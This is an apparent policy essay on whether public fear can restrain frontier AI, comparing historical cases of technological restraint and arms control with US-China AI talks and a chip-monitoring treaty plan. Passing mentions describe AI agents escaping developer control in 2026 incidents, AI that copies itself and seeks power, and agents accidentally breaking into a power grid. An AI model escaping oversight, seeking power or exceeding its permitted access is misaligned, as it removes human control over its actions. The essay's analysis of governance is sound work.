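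The Senate vote was easy for voters to follow because it was a simple public choice about whether states could regulate AI at all. Colorado's law died in a long argument over details that few voters would have followed. A conditional pause could be defeated in the same way because it would depend on technical thresholds.

Regulation now has organised money behind it from Public First, which outspent its rival. But Public First's backers include people who build frontier AI, and neither network wants to halt development. A campaign for a pause can't count on that money, so it would need much stronger commitment from voters than a campaign for audits.

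### Turning anger at data centers on frontier AI

The movement against data centers has the commitment that campaigns against superintelligence lack, and some politicians want to combine the two. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), proposed in March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. A halt would cost AI companies money every month, which would give them a reason to accept a safety law, but also a reason to press for the weakest law that could end the halt.

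The alliance would bring together people who agree on little else. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both oppose data centers. But people who oppose a local data center don't necessarily want to stop AI. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the campaign for a ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she does not oppose AI or development in general.

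The industry can address many of these complaints without changing its models. Soon after the election, the advocacy group Infrastructure for America published a pledge for developers to pay for their own power and minimise their water use. If developers keep it, some opponents will have what they wanted and may drop their opposition.

The 13% probably understates how many people also fear the technology, since respondents gave their reasons in their own words and may have mentioned only the most immediate one. CBS found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good also opposed data centers in their communities. In focus groups, Cygnal's founder heard people call the buildings "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance. An organiser could talk with those people about frontier AI.

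The construction bans would do little to slow frontier AI. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that most of the workload in data centers is ordinary cloud computing, although AI drives most new construction. If bans reduced a company's total computing power by 10%, and it used a quarter of the original total to train new models, it could leave training untouched by cutting its other uses by about 13%. The bans may even help the largest companies, because their existing data centers become more valuable when competitors can't build new ones. That would worsen the concentration of power that some supporters of the bans fear.

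A state could get more from its control over data-center construction by setting conditions for approval. Voters in the Ohio village of Perry chose to hold developers to their promises on jobs and tax revenue instead of banning data centers. A state could similarly require outside audits of the models that a large new data center will train. This would apply a power that voters have shown they will use to the danger that worries safety campaigners. Several large states would have to act together, because developers could otherwise build in a state that asked for less. The condition would also have to cover tenants, because the company that builds a data center is often not the one that trains models inside it.

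## Civilian technologies held back by fear

Scientists and governments have restrained technologies that people feared, though American law does not yet restrain frontier AI. Campaigners cite the earlier cases as proof that nobody has to build something just because it is possible. Sceptics reply that none of those technologies was as valuable as AI.

Five technologies make useful comparisons with advanced AI. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Reproductive cloning would create a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants inherit. The other two are nuclear power and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

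| Technology | Who feared what | Benefits already felt | Who lost by restraint | Binding? | How long it held, and what changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists feared that new germs would escape from laboratories | None | A few research groups | No, though later rules bound laboratories with federal grants | Seven months, until scientists agreed on safety rules |
| Human cloning | Politicians, churches and scientists feared deformed children and an affront to human dignity | None | Some infertile couples | Yes in many countries, but the US has no federal ban | Since 1997, and it still holds |
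| Heritable genome editing | Scientists feared errors that children would pass on, and "designer babies" | None | Some families with genetic diseases | In many countries, but weakly in China before 2018 | One researcher broke it in 2018, and governments then tightened it |
| Nuclear power | Residents and voters feared accidents, radiation and waste | Electricity | Power companies, their customers and people who breathe coal smoke | Yes | In the US since the late 1970s, now weakening as demand for power grows; in Germany since 2011 |
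| Solar geoengineering | Climate scientists and environmental groups feared side effects and an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels | None | Researchers, and countries that warming harms | Mostly no | Few papers until 2006, and hardly any outdoor experiments since |

### Cloning, edited embryos and a cooler planet

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and many countries later made it a crime. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person since.

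Congress never passed its own ban on human cloning. Almost every member opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about whether to forbid cloning embryos for medical research as well. The House twice voted to forbid both, but the Senate passed neither bill. The shared fear did not produce a federal law because members could not agree on what to ban. Cloning is also weak evidence that fear can stop a tempting technology, because there was little money in it and trying it on people would have been reckless when only one lamb, Dolly, had been born from 277 attempts.

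Genome editing is easier and potentially more useful. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to make edited babies until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". The Statement on Superintelligence sets very similar conditions. The summit's declaration was not binding, and in November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already prohibited this but carried no criminal penalty. A court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally, and China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

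In *We can prevent progress*, Katja Grace cites human genetic modification as something countries have barely pursued, although it could make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to hold back. The restraint survived He Jiankui's breach, which put only a few children at risk. A breach of a ban on superintelligence could be much worse. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) observes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with how much people built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could endanger the world, a rule that works nearly everywhere would not be enough.

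Solar geoengineering is a better test of whether countries will resist a tempting technology, because the possible gains are so large. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone could make a net gain of about $10 billion a year, but none has tried.

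For decades scientists hardly published on solar geoengineering. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Outdoor experiments still met opposition. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to fly a test balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, objected in an open letter, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

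AI Impacts explains how opposition at one stage of a technology's development can block the next. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so public funders rarely pay for experiments, and governments won't deploy something nobody has tested. This restraint has begun to loosen. In 2025, a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments. Similar restraint would be hard to achieve for frontier AI, because the companies that run the experiments fund them themselves.

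### How biologists paused their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a simple way to make bacteria copy foreign DNA, which would soon let many laboratories do work that only a few specialists could do before.

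In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they didn't naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories had no power to enforce the pause, but they included Cohen and Boyer and were among the people best placed to do the work. As far as anyone could tell, every laboratory complied.

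The pause was also unusually easy to check, because biologists earn credit for experiments by publishing them. Anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to benefit. An AI company can profit from a forbidden training run without telling anyone.

About 140 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed on stricter precautions for work they judged more dangerous. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while riskier work required sealed rooms and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists would continue to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as those with DNA from highly infectious organisms. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering humans off the agenda, which made agreement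 much easier.

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines. Universities that ignored them could lose their grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies. The public also became alarmed, and that summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It asked a panel of residents to study the question, and in early 1977 it allowed the work to go ahead under a city law. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research nationally, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

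Commercial pressure came quickly. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and three groups raced to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the government had not yet approved, and had to repeat the work. A Harvard team flew to England to use a military laboratory secure enough for its experiment. Genentech won in 1978. It had built its gene from chemicals, so the strictest rules on human DNA did not apply. American regulators approved the insulin in 1982.

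By then the government had relaxed most of the guidelines, because tests suggested that the laboratory strains of *E. coli* were too weak to cause an epidemic. This suggests that restrictions adopted out of fear don't always outlast their reasons. But the guidelines could be relaxed because researchers were able to study the danger safely and found it smaller than they had feared. In the meantime, they could also work on building safer laboratories and developing weaker bacteria. There is no agreed equivalent of this work for superintelligence, so an AI pause on the same model would have no obvious end point.

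The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause resembles Berg's letter, but most of its signatories weren't training the models it covered. "Pacing the Frontier" is more similar, since many of its signatories do train such models, but they asked for the means to slow down and kept working. Berg's colleagues were giving up a few months of research that nobody was selling yet. It is much harder to ask the same of employees whose companies would lose revenue and might lose their lead.

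### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. *The axis of US decline* mentions a commission plan from the 1960s for a thousand plants by that year. Nuclear power has instead supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Between 1978 and 2013, no company started building a reactor that it later finished.

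AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, traces the opposition to nuclear power back to local protests such as those at Bodega Bay in California, where a company gave up a planned plant in 1964. The protesters built national organisations, but these could not defeat nuclear power in national politics, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. No law forbade new plants, but rising costs stopped their construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built, so engineers had to redo finished work.

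Korzekwa adds that the damage compounds, because engineers usually learn to build something more cheaply as they build more of it. Nuclear power seems to have followed this pattern at first. Once regulation and opposition reduced the number of new plants, engineers had less practice, costs stayed high, and high costs discouraged further orders. Regulators had little reason to break the cycle, because people would blame them for an accident at a plant they approved, but would not credit them for a plant that ran safely or blame them for a plant that was never built.

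It is uncertain how much of this was due to fear. AI Impacts can't say whether activists deliberately used regulation to make plants unaffordable or the commission simply had no incentive to keep them cheap. Growth in electricity demand also slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and power companies were cancelling orders years before Three Mile Island. Public fear probably made the rules stricter, but a healthier market might have absorbed some of the cost.

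The United States lost a lot by holding back nuclear power. If nuclear plants had replaced coal for another 20% of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, they would have prevented around 20,000 deaths a year, because coal causes about 25 deaths per million megawatt-hours, mostly through air pollution. Customers would also have saved $16 billion a year if better rules had made nuclear power $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour than coal, which is AI Impacts' rough assumption. Replacing natural gas instead would have saved about 2,000 lives a year and almost no money.

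Few people noticed these losses, because nobody can name the patients whom cleaner air would have saved. This helped the restraint last. Critics of an AI pause fear the same kind of hidden loss. Supporters can answer that the same figures show how much a rich country will give up to avoid a danger it dreads, even without a ban.

After more than forty years, the restraint on nuclear power is weakening, partly because technology companies want electricity for AI. Data centers used 4.4% of American electricity over the past decade and may use 12% by 2028, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also reports that President Trump signed four executive orders in May 2025 to expand nuclear energy. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes technology firms as among the main backers of the revival. Both parties support it, and the Biden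 administration had already committed $900 million to it in 2024. Companies also plan to reopen closed reactors. CounterPunch's *Nuclear Goes Political* (2025), which opposes this, lists one at Three Mile Island, where Microsoft has agreed to buy the power.

### Germany's phase-out

German opposition to nuclear power also began locally, with protests in the 1970s against a planned plant at Wyhl. The activists later helped found the Green Party, which entered a coalition government in 1998 and agreed to a slow phase-out. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government let the plants run longer, a decision worth about €73 billion in extra profit to their owners.

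In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Large protests followed in Germany, and the Greens threatened Chancellor Angela Merkel's party in state elections. Within months, her government decided to close every reactor by 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas became scarce, Germany kept the last three running a little longer, but still closed them in April 2023.

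AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, did $1.8 billion of harm through extra carbon emissions, and killed about 1,100 more people a year through air pollution. The estimated benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion a year. By these figures the decision was a bad one, but it was binding and survived both a change of government and an energy crisis.

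The Fukushima accident mattered in Germany because opponents of nuclear power had spent thirty years building a party that could use it. France had anti-nuclear protests too, but its government adopted its nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a parliamentary debate, and the country still gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. So similar fear and the same accident led to opposite policies in neighbouring countries. For AI, this suggests that an alarming incident will affect policy much more in a country where people who want restraint already hold seats in the legislature and have a bill ready.

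Germany had advantages when it phased out nuclear power that a government pausing AI would lack. It could burn coal and import electricity, so people kept their electricity supply. It also agreed in 2021 to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. And no rival could threaten Germany by running more reactors.

### Preventing invention and preventing its spread

The studies of nuclear power and geoengineering are part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The project's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes three cases that AI Impacts has investigated and eleven more that it considers plausible. The third investigated case is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately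 infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. Ethics boards rarely allow these trials, and AI Impacts estimates that this restraint cost trillions of dollars during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The best reason to be careful with the three studies, given by Korzekwa, who summarized their lessons, is that it often isn't clear whether anyone who held back could have profited from going ahead. A power company that replaces coal with nuclear power saves lives but isn't paid for doing so, and a drug company that finishes a vaccine a month earlier may not sell more of it. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so the temptation to proceed would be stronger than in those cases, but he isn't sure how AI compares with drug development. However, the project's definition concerns harm to other people. An executive who believed that superintelligence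 would kill everyone would also have a personal reason to stop, which the owner of a nuclear plant never had.

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger uses such cases to answer Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who expect a long AI pause to require a global police state. He argues that governments can often prevent innovation with ordinary regulation, but that stopping an existing technology from spreading is much harder. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, where skilled people, investors and universities reinforce one another. If regulation breaks up such a cluster, the cluster usually doesn't reappear abroad, because countries that flout international rules tend not to attract inventors. But once a technology works, others know it is possible and can copy the design.

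Reactors are his main example. American regulation applied only in the United States, but countries that build new plants still use designs from before 1970. China's new pebble-bed reactor, which began producing power in 2021, is based on a German one that ran from 1967 to 1988. He Jiankui's experiment also fits the argument, because it copied earlier work. He had trained in the United States and used an editing tool that scientists elsewhere had invented for other purposes. But the Chinese reactor could also count against the argument. China finished what Germany had abandoned, which suggests that restraint in one country may only delay a technology until another wants it.

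For AI, Heninger's distinction favours acting before anyone has built superintelligence. It is less useful against misuse of models that people can already download. He concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research and that anyone can send a finished system abroad as software. But he thinks AI is easier to regulate in other ways, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and training takes a lot of expensive hardware. He also expects a long pause to slow the search for cheaper training methods, since talent and money would move to other industries.

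His 2023 argument that policymakers couldn't tell the promises of AI companies from the usual hype about new technology has also become less convincing. Trump and Johnson now oppose restraint largely because they believe the AI race is worth winning. One reader of the essay replied that governments would be slower to regulate AI than nuclear power because a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and recover its costs a few years later, much faster than with a nuclear plant.

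### Whether protest can beat a rich industry

In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity always spread eventually. In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison argues that these are the wrong comparison for AI, because a few tinkerers developed most of them, whereas a handful of rich corporations build frontier AI amid rivalry between governments. He looks instead at technologies that had similar backers and raised similar fears, and asks whether protest helped to restrain them.

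Harrison concludes that protests often helped hold a technology back. He estimates that they raised the chance of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points, of Harvard cancelling its Swedish balloon flight by 30 to 60 points, and of Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 points. European opinion turned against the crops within about three years, although they had caused no accident. The cloning of Dolly the sheep and an outbreak of mad cow disease, both unrelated to the crops, contributed to the change. Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case and had joined AI protests himself, so his figures are best read as informed guesses.

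One reader objected that none of these movements had faced an industry able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replied that other industries also had a lot at stake, citing the German power companies' €73 billion and climate lobbying of more than £150 million a year. His essay also notes that biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, or about $23 million a year, and still lost in Europe. The pro-industry network Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, which is more, but not vastly more after two decades of inflation. Spending on AI politics so far is therefore closer to spending in earlier fights than the objection implies.

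The objection is stronger as a prediction. European governments were restraining crops that mostly American companies wanted to sell, while an American pause would hit some of America's own largest companies. If such a law came close to passing, those companies could afford to spend many times more than they do now, and would have good reason to. Biotechnology firms also kept their home market, where farmers now plant more than 70 million hectares of modified crops, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe. The European campaign won a regional restriction, which is far less than stopping the technology.

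### Feared technologies that went ahead

Lists of restrained technologies leave out failed attempts at restraint. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching for examples of restraint, so its list can show that restraint is possible but not how often it works. Its 14 cases would be a success rate of 28% if people have seriously tried to stop 50 technologies, but under 3% if they have tried to stop 500.

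It is easy to find cases where fear failed to hold a technology back. In 1675 Charles II of England ordered coffee houses closed because he thought they bred sedition, but he withdrew the order within days. *The doomers were right* (algon33) lists coffee houses alongside television and other things that people warned against and then adopted, and argues that many of the warnings were accurate. A technology can spread because the fear of it was mistaken, or because people wanted the benefits more than they minded the harm.

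In vitro fertilisation is a closer match for cloning and genome editing. In the early 1970s, prominent scientists and ethicists warned that it would produce damaged children and erode respect for human life, and the American government effectively stopped funding research on it. Doctors in Britain went ahead with private money, and the first baby was born healthy in 1978, which did much to calm the fear. Infertile couples wanted the treatment badly enough to pay for it, and private clinics soon opened in the United States. More than ten million people have since been born this way.

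Of the failed attempts to restrict a civilian technology, the one against strong encryption most resembles the case of AI. In the 1990s the American government, afraid that criminals and foreign states would hide their messages, treated encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Programmers published it anyway, copies spread over the internet, and companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000. But anyone with a computer could write and copy encryption software, while training a frontier model still takes a very large data center.

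A reader of Heninger's essay suspected that the technologies people failed to stop are mainly those that someone can make cheaply and in secret. Encryption fits this well, but in vitro fertilisation doesn't quite fit, since its clinics operated openly and patients wanted the result. It seems that restraint can fail because a technology is easy to hide or because it is popular, and a pause would be hard to sustain if AI became both.

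The record is also biased in the other direction. Once people have abandoned a technology, it tends to look impractical in hindsight, so historians may overlook some cases where restraint succeeded. Supersonic airliners, for example, met strong public opposition in the United States, but they were also expensive and technically difficult. It is hard to say which of these reasons was decisive when Congress stopped funding an American version in 1971. The comparisons still have some use, but because of these two biases, the share of successes in any existing list can't be treated as a probability.

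### How closely AI resembles the five cases

The table compares frontier AI with the five cases on the features that made restraint easier or harder. It describes each technology as it was when people tried to restrain it.

| Technology | Few producers | Costly inputs | Large commercial value | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | At first | No | Not yet | Possible |
| Human cloning | Few with the skill | No | No | No |
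| Heritable genome editing | No | No | Uncertain | Little |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirect, through bomb materials |
| Solar geoengineering | Yes | Moderately | Little for companies | Little |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Very large | Yes |

Nuclear power is the closest match to advanced AI, and it was restrained in two large economies despite its commercial value. But AI would be harder to restrain, because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, whereas a reactor stays in one place and is easy for inspectors to see. Rising reactor costs also helped nuclear regulators, while the cost of training AI to a given level is falling fast.

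A small group of experts could see the danger of recombinant DNA before anyone else did, as with AI. But those experts were academics with few investors to answer to and no rival army to worry about. A lone researcher who ignores everyone else is a problem for both genome editing and AI, although nobody can yet train a frontier model alone. Cloning has the least in common with AI, since hardly anyone stood to gain from it.

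With geoengineering, as with superintelligence, one country could act alone and change conditions for everyone. No large country has done so, but none has had to fear that a rival would win a war by doing so first. A commenter on *We can prevent progress* argues more broadly that no technology on Grace's list combined a danger without a scientific consensus or concrete demonstration, a large economic cost of stopping, and a need for fast global coordination. The 2026 incidents have weakened the first obstacle, because people can now point to agents that escaped their developer's control. The need for global coordination remains, and the German and American restraints on nuclear power are little evidence that it can be met, since neither country needed the rest of the world to stop building reactors.

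## Whether fear can hold between rival governments

A government that stops building a weapon it fears must worry that a rival will continue, and a government that stopped developing superintelligence would have the same worry. A country that closes its nuclear reactors does not, so arms control is a better guide than nuclear power to whether frightened governments can commit to limits.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

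In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was running, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that governments first ban and destroy all bombs and arrange controls afterwards.

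Both the public and its leaders were afraid. Physicists who had built the bomb toured the United States warning that other countries would soon have it, and Baruch told the commission it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". But American officials feared other countries getting the bomb, while Stalin feared an American monopoly on it. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm and trust a closed country not to build bombs.

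Each government asked the other to take the first risk, and both refused. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet bomb exploded four years later, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

### The test ban, 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a product of the tests, in children's teeth. Protest movements grew in many countries, and governments began to seriously consider a test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but public fear wasn't enough to make the pause last, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

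The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. They wrote to each other about a ban on nuclear tests, and in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline, but they still could not agree on inspections. Underground tests can look like earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to make at least seven visits a year to Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans, which each side could detect without sending anyone into the other's country.

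The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy reassured his generals by promising a vigorous underground programme, and both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty did end most of the fallout, which was what the public feared most, and the protest movement shrank. An AI agreement could similarly make voters less afraid while the danger grew, if it kept alarming models off the market but allowed companies to go on training them in private.

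### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before there was any treaty. His advisers thought them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that poorer countries might copy the weapons. The public was also uneasy after thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah in 1968, although nerve gas was the likely cause.

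The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but it provided for no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed, then built a much larger secret programme, partly inside an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

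Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's renunciation was a cover story. They believed they were racing against an American programme, which in fact no longer existed. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, but they could also have shown Soviet officials that the Americans were telling the truth.

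The United States could survive a rival's cheating on the germ-weapons ban because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that gave up superintelligence might have no comparable deterrent. Cheating could also be as hard to detect as it was with germ weapons. A germ-weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, and a forbidden training run looks from outside like any other work in a data center.

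### The freeze movement and the INF Treaty, 1987

In the early 1980s a mass movement in the United States demanded that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, but the two governments never agreed to a freeze. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures that November. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. New American missiles arrived in Western Europe that autumn despite enormous protests, and Ronald Reagan won 49 states in 1984.

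In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much anti-nuclear protesters contributed. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives them much of the credit for pushing Reagan towards negotiation. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), puts more weight on Reagan's own fear. In late 1983 he watched a television film about nuclear war that left him depressed, and he learned that Soviet officials might have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. Admirers of his military build-up say that the Soviet Union negotiated because the United States had deployed missiles in Europe. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), emphasises the role of Soviet scientists with Western contacts, who helped persuade Gorbachev to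 accept restraint and inspections.

The antinuclear movement had faded well before Gorbachev took power in 1985 and made a deal possible, which weakens the strongest claims about its influence. But it probably affected the terms. In 1981, under pressure from European protesters, Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Many people thought he expected a refusal. When Gorbachev later accepted something very similar, Reagan could hardly reject his own proposal. Executives and politicians who now say they would slow down if everyone else did may one day find it just as hard to refuse.

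Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles but also escaped a more direct threat, because the American missiles could hit its territory within minutes, while the Soviet ones could not reach the continental United States. Each side inspected the other's bases and kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

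In these cases, public fear helped put restraint on the agenda, and leaders who had been frightened worked harder for a deal. Neither kind of fear removed the need for verification. The test ban held because violations could be detected from outside, and the INF Treaty held because inspectors could visit sites. The biological convention provided no way to check compliance.

### What China's leaders say about losing control

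China's government has put its fear of losing control of AI in writing. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that AI should always remain under human control. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee went further, publishing a framework that lists among future risks an AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

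Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), argued that worry about catastrophic risk was spreading from leading Chinese scientists to the Communist Party's leadership. His evidence included a major party document from July 2024 that called for oversight to keep AI safe. Such phrases are hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who uses it may be thinking of AI that escapes human control or of a chatbot that criticises the party.

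These texts contain no call to stop developing AI. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to brakes, which let a driver accelerate with confidence. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. China's leaders seem to fear losing control of AI but also to expect that they can keep control while building more of it, which is close to what most American executives say.

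Rival governments also care about who writes the rules. When a reporter asked whether talks between China and the United States were enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI exchange in September 2026, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid and constructive. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold regular talks. The next round was due in November.

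United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had agreed to meet on 27 November. Neither government appears to have confirmed that the meeting took place or to have published any results. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, eight days before that date, was a separate event.

After the Shenzhen talks, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower promise, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the other could check that it is keeping the new promise.

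The incident channel may be more useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Chinese officials might think their country was under attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other then. A channel would help only if officials heard about the accident in time. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other.

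Some people on the Chinese side want more than a telephone line. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, reported ideas for the November round, including a shared definition of "major risk" and deadlines for reporting a model that escapes control. The article also called for some consequence for a government that failed to report. In an essay for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system.

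None of this would slow either country's AI development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows, according to VOA. The Cold War hotline was also a modest step, and the test ban followed within two months, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had already come close to nuclear war. Trump and Xi have had no comparable scare over AI.

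### Counting chips

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed forecasts, published *AI 2040*, a proposal for the kind of treaty that Chan considers unlikely. *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries keep building more capable systems, but over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

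The plan depends on the scarcity of advanced chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, each government first finds and takes control of almost all the advanced chips in its country. It then moves them to licensed data centers called "whitesites", where auditors from the other country install equipment to monitor what the chips do. Other auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips go to the whitesites too. The monitoring technology doesn't exist yet, and the post estimates that it would take one or two years to develop.

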